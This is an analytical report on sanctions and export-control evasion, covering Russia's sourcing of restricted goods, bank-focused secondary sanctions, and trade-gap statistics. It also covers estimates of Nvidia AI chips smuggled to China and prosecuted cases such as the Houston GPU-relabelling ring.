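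The premium is a weaker guide to whether Russia gets what it needs. An HS code can cover cheap and expensive versions of the same product, and Russia already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better ones. Sellers also charge more when the buyer has few alternatives. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that Russia's import price index rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, although its new suppliers were cheaper on average. The authors' institute, CEPII (2025), attributes the rise mainly to exporters' higher margins, with about 3% due to transport and insurance. Other countries had fully replaced the lost supply for two thirds of strategic products. Paying four times as much for a chip would hardly stop missile production when the chip is a tiny part of the missile's cost.

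### Contracts and blacklists

The EU tried to control resale through private contracts. Its twelfth sanctions package, of December 2023, requires exporters of certain sensitive goods, including those on the Common High Priority List, to prohibit buyers, by contract, from re-exporting them to Russia or for use there. The contract must provide a remedy for breach, and an exporter who learns of a breach must report it to its national authority. The rule has applied since 20 March 2024, with more time for older contracts and an exemption for sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan.

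Any effect of the "no re-export to Russia" clause is hard to find in the trade figures, because the clause began just after foreign banks started refusing Russian payments. A buyer who intends to sell to Russia can sign it as easily as any other end-use promise. The clause probably has more effect on legitimate distributors, who now risk losing a supplier and so have a reason to ask about their own customers.

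Blacklisting punishes traders after the goods have shipped. On 30 October 2024 the United States sanctioned 275 people and firms in 17 jurisdictions (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers*, 2024). One was Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company that had expanded into computers. A Bloomberg analysis, which The Edge Malaysia republished on 28 October, traced 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers, worth $300 million, from Shreya to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024. Specifications for 998 of them listed Nvidia H100s. This model holds eight GPUs, so those 998 servers alone contained almost 8,000 chips.

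This was real transshipment, since Indian records show that 1,407 servers of the same model arrived from Malaysia between March and August. Dell's Indian subsidiary had ordered them from another Dell company in Singapore. Selling to Russia was legal in India. Dell said that it had stopped all sales to Russia in February 2022 and requires resellers to follow export controls.

Shreya's earlier trade suggests that a blacklist may do little to disrupt an intermediary. Its first computer shipment, in September 2022, went to the Russian company Lanprint. Washington sanctioned Lanprint and a related company a year later, but Shreya had stopped dealing with both two months earlier and moved its business to Main Chain, a company founded in January 2023. By the time the United States blacklisted Shreya itself, the servers had been in Russia for months. Blacklisting a company with an ordinary business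 also has side effects. Treasury had to clarify that Americans could still deal with Shreya in medicines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Summary of October 30 OFAC, State and BIS Measures Against Russia*.

### The threat to banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the United States sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. According to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), this applies whether or not the bank knew what the transaction was for, which is stricter than the knowledge standard for server builders. A bank also has more at stake than a small trader, because it can hardly make dollar payments without access to the American financial system. Ordinary sanctions often just move trade to another route, as the blog Moneyness (2024) points out,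 and the threat to banks was meant to reach those other routes.

Turkey reacted first. Its banks halted transactions with Russia for a month, and its exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39% lower than a year earlier. In the first quarter, its reported exports of high-priority goods to Russia and neighbouring countries fell 40% from the previous quarter, to $93 million. Its total exports to Russia fell by a third from a year earlier, so a good deal of harmless trade suffered too. The EU's contract clause cannot have caused most of this, since it came into force only eleven days before the quarter ended.

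China's exports to Russia fell by nearly 16% in March 2024, and a source told The Moscow Times (2024) that Chinese banks were returning about 80% of payments. The disruption eased, and Ribakova's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Export Controls and Technology Transfer* (2025), put the fall in exports over the first half of the year at about 1%. Total trade between the two countries ended 2024 slightly above the 2023 level, with some 90% of it in yuan and roubles, which made it less dependent on dollar accounts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes payments for sanctioned oil through regional banks, intermediaries and shell companies, and sellers of electronics can presumably use similar channels. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium on Chinese goods after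 the order, although sellers might be expected to charge more if getting paid had become much harder.

The change in India was the most abrupt. Its monthly exports to Russia in the tier that includes discrete electronic components rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The Dell servers probably account for much of this, given their value and dates. In July, the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned in a letter that banks serving Russia's military industry risked sanctions. (Risinger and colleagues say the letter went to the Indian Banks' Association, while Bloomberg names an industry federation.) In September, exports in that tier fell to $7 million, which Risinger and colleagues attribute mainly to the threat of sanctions. The blacklisting of Shreya in late October came too late to explain the drop. A large order might have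 been complete, but similar warnings to Central Asian governments also led to changes in behaviour.

Chupilkin and colleagues found earlier evidence that banks matter: in 2022 and 2023, sanctioned products that usually depend on trade finance, the loans and payment guarantees with which banks support a sale, were rerouted much less than others. Pressure on payments thus seems to have had a larger and faster effect than the checks on goods, at least in Turkey and India. Banks also relied on those checks, since they need the HS list and the blacklists to know which payments to refuse. In the Bank of Finland model in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, targeted export bans that apply to companies in third countries also cut Russia's imports of critical technology.

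Washington eventually acted on its threat, and by January 2025 it had sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. It accused the bank of making payments for Promsvyazbank, the main bank of Russia's defence industry, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2025). Promsvyazbank was also Shreya's largest lender. The think tank CEPA reports that the Trump administration has since largely refrained from adding pressure, while the EU adopted its twentieth sanctions package in April 2026. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) notes progress against circumvention in the first half of 2026 but describes the sanctions as largely unchanged overall.

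Trade totals for these years are a poor test of the controls. *China–Russia Trade Falls Nearly 9% in 2025 Amid Sanctions Pressure* (Kulakova, 2025) reports that China's exports to Russia fell by 11.9% in the first ten months of 2025. But BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that in the first half of the year car exports fell sharply while machinery and equipment exports rose. Risinger and Hilgenstock's July 2026 figures still showed Russia's imports of listed goods below the pre-war level, with about three quarters coming from China.

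### Servers compared with components

Shreya's servers cost about $260,000 each, and in five months their value came to half of Turkey's high-priority exports for all of 2023. Banks can notice payments that large more easily than thousands of small orders for capacitors. A seller who knows where the servers are going should also worry when a drug company suddenly buys them. There are only a few server builders and large distributors, so they could check their customers as banks do. This is difficult with ordinary chips because so many wholesalers handle them. The working paper summarised by FREE Policy Briefs recommends such checks for manufacturers as well as lenders.

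Servers are easier to divert than their size suggests. Air freight for a machine weighing roughly 100 kilograms costs very little compared with the machine itself, and the Dell servers crossed two borders after leaving Malaysia. Unlike static converters, AI chips also have no equally good substitute, so a buyer who cannot get them lawfully has more reason to look for a way around the controls.

Ribakova advised Congress to treat the controls on Russia as a pilot for a future confrontation with China. The threat of sanctions on banks would be harder to repeat with China. Executive Order 14114 concerns Russia's military industry and does not cover a Malaysian reseller's payment for servers that end up in Shenzhen. Sanctions on a large Chinese bank would also do far more damage to the US economy than sanctions on Keremet did. Banks in Malaysia or Singapore are more like the Turkish and Indian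 ones, since they need dollars and often handle the payment before the goods move on. But a bank there would see the reseller's name, the amount and perhaps the customs code 8471.50, and if the reseller lied about its customer, the payment would look like any other computer purchase.

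## What trade statistics show about misclassified goods and smuggled chips

Chupilkin and colleagues found the goods that never reached Kazakhstan by comparing European export records with Kazakh import records. Economists call this kind of comparison mirror statistics. They usually measure the difference with logarithms:

gap = log(exports recorded by the sender) − log(imports recorded by the receiver)

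If both countries record $100 million, the gap is zero. If the receiver records only $80 million, the gap is about 0.22. A negative gap means the receiver recorded more than the sender. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two figures, so researchers can compare products with very different volumes of trade. Honest errors also produce gaps, so a gap is stronger evidence of false declarations if it grows when traders have more to gain from lying.

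### China's missing imports from Hong Kong

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, tested for this in the trade from Hong Kong to mainland China. They chose 1998 because China kept the same tariffs all year. They compared the two sets of records for each six-digit HS code, leaving out products with missing records, products with several tax rates under one code and products that Hong Kong almost entirely passed on from elsewhere. This left 1,663 products. They then estimated how the gap varied with the tax on each one, which was the tariff plus value-added tax and averaged 36%:

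gap = α + β × tax + error

β was about 3, meaning that a tax rate one percentage point higher went with a gap about 3% wider. This has an odd consequence for tax revenue. At a rate of 33%, one more point raises the tax on each declared dollar by 3%, but importers then declare 3% fewer dollars. Above that rate, a tax increase loses money even if traders import as much as before.

The average gap was negative, even though hidden imports would make it positive. Hong Kong's re-exports of other countries' goods were more than five times as large as its own exports in the data, and Chinese customs apparently recorded some of them as Hong Kong goods. These errors made the size of the gap a poor measure of evasion. The link between the gap and tax rates was more reliable, because China taxed a product at the same rate whether Hong Kong had made it or only passed it on, so there was no reason for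 the errors to be more common among highly taxed goods.

Fisman and Wei also looked for relabelling. Products under the same four-digit HS heading are often similar enough that an importer can declare one as another. If importers did this, a product's gap should be wider when China taxed similar products lightly, and Fisman and Wei found that it was. Each extra point of tax on the similar products narrowed the gap by 3–5%, and the estimated effect of the product's own tax rose to 5–8%. When they measured the gap in quantities instead of values, the two effects were about equal and opposite. Importers thus seem to have declared roughly the right total quantity of goods, but put some of it under the wrong codes.

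For example, the highest and lowest tax rates within a furniture heading differed by 20 points on average in 1996, and the gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that difference in the gap shrank to about 3%. The effect of the tax rate also disappeared where all imports of a product were exempt from tariffs and importers had little to gain by lying. Tax rates predicted the gap poorly for individual products, since much of its variation had nothing to do with tax, but bad record-keeping can't easily explain these results.

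### Why goods went through Hong Kong

Tax evasion can also affect the route that goods take. Much of the trade with China went through Hong Kong, although this brought no legal tax advantage. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008) calculated the share of each product's exports to China that took this route, for 29 exporting countries from 1996 to 2001. The share averaged 23%, and on average it was 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of tariff.

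The average tariff was 19%, so evasion would account for about 5.5 of the 23 points, or almost a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong. That is probably a high estimate. When Fisman and colleagues looked only at changes in the tariff on the same product over time, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17, which would make the share roughly 9–14%.

The link between tariffs and indirect trade was absent among products that almost always entered China tariff-free. It appeared both for standardised goods and for goods whose quality varies, although middlemen with special knowledge should matter mainly for the latter. An earlier version, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, used Singapore as a control. Singapore was also an entrepôt but offered less scope for evasion, and the link was absent there.

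The comparison with AI chips is fairly direct, since a Chinese buyer who cannot get a chip from the United States without a licence has an even stronger reason to use a middleman than an importer facing a 19% tariff. But the studies of Hong Kong show that most indirect trade had causes other than evasion, and the same may be true of servers that pass through South-East Asia.

### The server gap between Malaysia and China

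In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a comparison of this kind for servers, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion. In the formula, the gap is log(0.6) − log(3.8), or about −1.85, so China recorded more than six times as much as Malaysia.

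In chip smuggling, exporters would have had more to hide than importers, whereas in Fisman and Wei's study the importers hid goods from Chinese customs. China does not ban the sale of chips under US export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a Chinese importer can declare servers accurately. A Malaysian exporter who sends controlled chips to China without a licence breaks US law. Since 2025 the exporter has also needed a Malaysian permit for American AI chips, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

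Two seizures suggest how servers could be missing from Malaysian records. In June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers containing AI chips, worth about $13 million, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork described them as computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The shipment that Fortune describes, which Malaysia announced in October, was travelling between two Asian countries, and its servers were declared as electric components. If these machines had reached China, Chinese customs could have recorded servers where Malaysia had recorded components or nothing. But the two shipments together are worth less than 1% of the gap, and both came after the period it covers.

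Two innocent explanations, freight costs and timing, account for little of the difference. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not, but adding a generous 10% for these would raise Malaysia's figure only from $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December may count as imports in January, but China recorded about $160 million of these servers in an average month, so a whole month's delay would explain only around 5% of the difference.

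Price differences could explain more of the gap. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If Malaysian exporters declared the lower price and Chinese importers the higher one, the same machines would be worth up to twice as much in China's records. Even a doubling would leave a ratio of about three to one unexplained.

Rules about origin are a more serious problem. Customs authorities usually record imports by the country that made the goods, and exports by their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries' figures then differ even though every declaration was accurate. Hong Kong records its re-exports by country of origin, so it should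 be possible to check how often this happened.

Under the same rule, China should record a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it spent a month in Malaysia, so many diverted servers should not be in the $3.8 billion. They would be included if their papers gave Malaysia as the country of origin, or if Chinese customs made the kind of mistake it made with Hong Kong's re-exports in 1998. The gap may therefore leave out some of the smuggling through Malaysia and include amounts unrelated to smuggling.

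Free zones might also explain much of the discrepancy. Statistical offices generally leave out goods that only pass through a country, and this may include a server that lands in an airport's free zone and soon flies on. That would explain why Malaysia did not record the server, but it would be little evidence of whether the shipment was legal.

Some of the servers could well have been legal, since the customs code for servers does not show which chips are inside. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. Servers with H20s that went through a Malaysian free zone would have widened the gap without breaking US rules. Monthly figures would help show how much of the gap these servers could explain. If most of it dates from after April 2025, they cannot be the main explanation.

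Fisman and Wei's test for relabelling would also help. If exporters declared servers as computer parts, Malaysia should have recorded exporting far more parts to China than China recorded importing from Malaysia. If ordinary computers that need no licence show a gap of similar size, the cause is probably how the two countries keep records.

The $3.2 billion gap is too large for freight, timing and prices to explain, but origin rules and transit could account for much of it. It is also only one gap for one type of goods, and lacks the variation in incentives that made the Hong Kong study persuasive. Juniewicz's description of the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling seems about right.

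Malaysia had enough machines to make smuggling on this scale possible. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Many of these presumably went to Malaysia's new data centres. If the whole $3.2 billion was for AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, it would have bought roughly 100,000 chips.

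Records of individual shipments show much less trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, so it would have missed a server declared as computer parts. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as part of larger contracts and through uncredentialed suppliers.

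### Estimates of the total

Most estimates of chip smuggling rely on court cases and journalism instead of customs data. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch counts an older A100 as about a third of an H100e and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about two and a half. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

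Epoch reached this number with two models. Its diversion model starts with chips that left the legitimate supply chain. Twelve cases from indictments and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two of them make up almost 90% of the total. Servers that Super Micro employees allegedly diverted account for 141,000 H100e, and chips that seemed to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud, account for 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for.

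Epoch then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers got there, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The indictment alleges that most of the Super Micro servers went to China, but prosecutors specified only $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, as having arrived. Epoch also assumed that reporting was about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range lowers the documented total to roughly 150,000 H100e.

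The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. The estimate depends more on this rate than on any other assumption. Epoch's median is about 25%, but its 90% range is 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. With 150,000 H100e documented, the total would be 1.5 million at a rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25%, 250,000 at 60% and 190,000 at 80%. The discrepancy between 60% and 80% therefore affects the low end of the estimate but makes little difference to the middle. Epoch's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from all the ranges, gives a median of 530,000 for this model, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

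Epoch based the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but two schemes make up most of the documented total, and large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. If so, the detected quarter of schemes could account for much more than a quarter of the chips, and dividing the documented total by 25% would overstate the number smuggled.

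The resale model estimates smuggling from the black market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each with between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers whom journalists can find, which raises the estimate to nearly 150,000. For April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose, Epoch allowed for much larger sellers because the Financial Times had reported that one sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

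The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e over the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch blended the two models and gave more weight to the diversion model. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging them pulls the median up.

Epoch also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimates, since the combined interval starts at 290,000 and the diversion model alone goes as low as 180,000.

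The best-known earlier estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at 140,000, with an interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compared all three:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
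| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The chip counts are closer than the H100e figures because Epoch assumed newer chips. In its 2024 estimate about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% for CNAS, and in 2025 about half were Blackwells. The similar chip counts provide only limited support for one another because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method and some of its ranges for the resale model. The two halves of Epoch's estimate also share some evidence, because five of the smaller cases appear in both and some of the servers on sale in China may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

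Other recent figures are higher or cover more than smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s. That number is well above Epoch's median but within its interval, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. That share includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, which Epoch left out because US rules generally allowed such rentals.

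### If Super Micro and Megaspeed overlap

Epoch counted the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, separately. The first Super Micro indictment identified the buyer only as Company-1, and Epoch thought this was probably not Megaspeed, because Megaspeed's suppliers appeared to be Nvidia and another server builder, Aivres. A December 2026 indictment links the two cases, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

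Correcting for double counting could lower the documented total by at most Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in servers from the Super Micro case, the total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000, or from about a quarter to about 15% of China's legally imported and home-made computing capacity. If half were, it would fall to about 226,000. If the missing chips came from Aivres or directly from Nvidia, they were not in Super Micro's servers, and the total would stay the same even if the same people ran both schemes. A complete overlap therefore seems unlikely unless the reports about Megaspeed's suppliers were wrong.

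The effect on the central estimate would be smaller. Epoch had already discounted the Megaspeed chips heavily, so removing them would lower the diversion model's result by about 30%. The resale model does not depend on these cases, so the combined median would probably fall to around 550,000 H100e.

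## Relabelled GPUs and front companies: the Houston case and others like it

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up most of the smuggling that Epoch AI could document. Other prosecutions involve fewer chips, but some of their court papers show in detail who lied to whom. The fullest account comes from the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Houston. The department announced it on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, pointed out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

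### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston suburbs, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in funding came from China. Hao Global had existed since 2014 but did no business until October 2024, and the local news site Covering Katy reports that it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address.

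Investigators call someone like Hsu a straw purchaser because he buys in his own name for a customer he conceals. His supplier was the server builder Lenovo, and the court papers contain no sign that Lenovo knew about the scheme. The Wire China used those papers to reconstruct his first two orders.

The first, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. They cost $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, which made the deal look like a domestic sale that needed no export licence. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A freight company collected the boards in North Carolina in November and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

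The second order, for 300 baseboards, was worth $55.6 million. The customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time he said the end user was an AI company in Thailand. He tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta in February, but BIS agents detained them.

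The $160 million covers everything Hsu ordered, but he paid for only about a third of it. At the prices in these two orders, the $53 million he paid would have bought about 2,300 chips, and the Atlanta shipment held up to 256 of them. If Lenovo delivered only what he paid for, no more than about 2,000 of the 7,000 chips he ordered could have reached China. Even 7,000 would be about 1% of Epoch's estimate of all smuggling through 2025. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told the magazine that schemes of this size probably can't supply the largest AI developers but may supply research institutes or military users with smaller clusters.

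### Labels in a New Jersey warehouse

After Atlanta, Hsu began sending the chips to warehouses around New York. BIS agents describe what happened there in two sworn statements. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) covers the case against Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) covers the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran a data centre services company in Virginia for its parent in Beijing. Both men pleaded not guilty, so what follows about them is allegation.

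Workers hired by Gong covered or removed Nvidia's labels and put on new ones with the brand name SANDKYAN, which agents could not connect to any real company. The workers visited the warehouses as "engineers", supposedly to test the goods. Gong organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One worker told agents that Gong never explained the purpose of the labels, but he had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected that "it was not a good thing".

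The export papers matched the new labels. From 12 March 2025 a New York shipping company filed export declarations for adapter groups, adapter modules and adapter boards. It gave a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination, declared that no licence was necessary and left the ECCN blank. The named exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. Agents also found shipping papers that named the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" adapters, which they believe were GPUs.

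As far as the complaints show, an informant exposed the scheme, although the government had already held these export declarations for two months. On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that ran the New Jersey warehouse and learned that it was storing 14 pallets of GPUs bound for China, with another 26 on the way. It isn't clear who first alerted the agents. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", and he argued for paying people who make such reports.

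Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and watched two men changing labels. One of them told him in Mandarin that the new labels were for "export purposes". When agents returned the next day, every pallet from the previous day's work had SANDKYAN labels, and BIS moved the goods to a government facility. The goods were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 H200 baseboards, which would hold 728 chips. Not all of the goods came from Hsu. Two shipping documents named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and an invoice for 100 H200s listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination.

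### A ransom and a cover story

The buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. A man trying to recover them contacted the agent and offered $1 million for their return, provided his own people could inspect them first. According to Fox, Yuan arranged for six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. He also agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May they opened the boxes and checked the contents against a list that described the relabelled boards as H200s. The $1 million then arrived in a bank account the government had set up. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, and BIS agents detained everything.

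The group then allegedly discussed telling BIS that Yuan's company had bought the chips for use in the United States. One planning document described the supposed seller, a Colorado company, as a shell that would not survive close scrutiny. It also listed contracts and correspondence that did not exist and that someone would have to create. Yuan doubted this would work, because some of the dates were wrong and BIS would notice. The messages suggest that a request for past records can expose a false end user even when each form looks fine, because a real purchase leaves months of invoices, payments and emails.

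A separate shipment of 85 A100s, worth $663,000, passed through the offices of Yuan's company in Virginia. One of his employees, who was cooperating with agents, told them about it. Agents followed the chips to another New Jersey warehouse and found them labelled as "contactor controllers" for a buyer in Germany. After that visit, the papers listed a company in Taipei as the destination instead. BIS stopped the shipment, opened all 26 boxes on 10 June and found the A100s.

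### Five other cases

In the Tampa case, from November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a real estate company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes four planned exports. The first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, took about 400 A100s to China. Agents stopped the other two, which were for ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. Fortune (2025) reports that one defendant owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs, so a company that was supposed to check buyers was allegedly part of the scheme.

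The Los Angeles case concerns ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte that two people founded shortly after the first controls in 2022. Pakistan Today's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips* puts the value of the technology, which included H100s, at tens of millions of dollars. The company made at least 21 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia. Exports to those countries needed no licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States, as EconoTimes notes. But according to the agent's affidavit, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the declared recipients.

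In the March 2026 case, prosecutors allege that two Americans and a Hong Kong national started planning in mid-2023 to buy servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. The declared customer was a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the seller as probably Super Micro.

The Earthmade Computer case is the largest of these. In October 2026 agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on an indictment accusing him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui sold to the Chinese government. Lui allegedly bought the servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and gave false documents that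 named permitted end users and destinations.

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Anyone who saw both the payments and the export papers should have found this odd, because shipping companies usually charge for moving goods rather than paying for them. In one transaction, Lui allegedly shipped 27 servers worth $7.6 million to Malaysia. An alleged accomplice later admitted to an official there that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. If the other servers cost about the same, the alleged $300 million would have bought more than a thousand.

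The sixth case involved exports from Taiwan rather than the United States. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, charged nine people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. The group forged papers to show that the servers would stay in Taiwan, according to The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China, some through Indonesia and Japan, and that officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). At eight chips per server, the 74 servers would contain 592 B300s.

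The accused include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of Albatron, one of Super Micro's distributors, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reports that the main charges are forgery and breach of trust, an offence against one's own employer. A ninth person is charged over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor.

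The table splits the Houston case in two because the ring told different lies at different stages.

| Case | False statement | Transit country | Quantity | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, first orders | End user in the US or Thailand | Singapore, Malaysia | About 7,000 GPUs ordered for $160 million, a third paid for | BIS detained a shipment in Atlanta |
| Houston, relabelled goods | GPUs declared as adapters or contactor controllers | Canada; Taiwan planned | $31 million detained, earlier shipments unknown | Informants at a logistics company and at Yuan's company |
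| Tampa | Real estate company as buyer | Malaysia, Thailand | 400 A100s sent; 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Agents stopped two of four exports |
| Los Angeles | Recipients in Singapore and Malaysia | Singapore, Malaysia | At least 21 shipments, tens of millions of dollars | Payments from China and Hong Kong |
| Thai buyer | End user in Thailand | Thailand | No GPUs from Nvidia, by its account | Nvidia's checks, by its account |
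| Earthmade | Permitted end users and destinations | Malaysia, Singapore | Over $300 million | Payments; a statement to a Malaysian official |
| Keelung | Servers would stay in Taiwan | Indonesia, Japan | 74 of 130 servers reached China | Seizure of 56 at the border |

The last column is only a rough guide to how the investigations began. Prosecutors seldom reveal what first made them suspicious, and the evidence in an indictment may have turned up much later.

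### False goods and false destinations

All six cases involved a false statement about the buyer or the destination, but only the Houston ring is accused of also misdescribing the goods. Officials stopped about $31 million worth of misdescribed goods in the Houston case and about $25 million worth in the two Malaysian seizures of 2026. Much more was allegedly sent with false users and destinations, including $300 million worth by Earthmade alone. The Super Micro case also concerns who the real buyer was, and Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, puts its total at about $2.5 billion.

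A seller knows what it is selling, so the buyer can only deceive it about who wants the chips and where they will go. A false description of the goods becomes useful later, when they have to cross a border. Until November 2026, a smuggler who declared a server truthfully and named an ordinary company in Malaysia usually needed no licence, so calling the server an adapter added a lie that anyone could disprove by opening the box.

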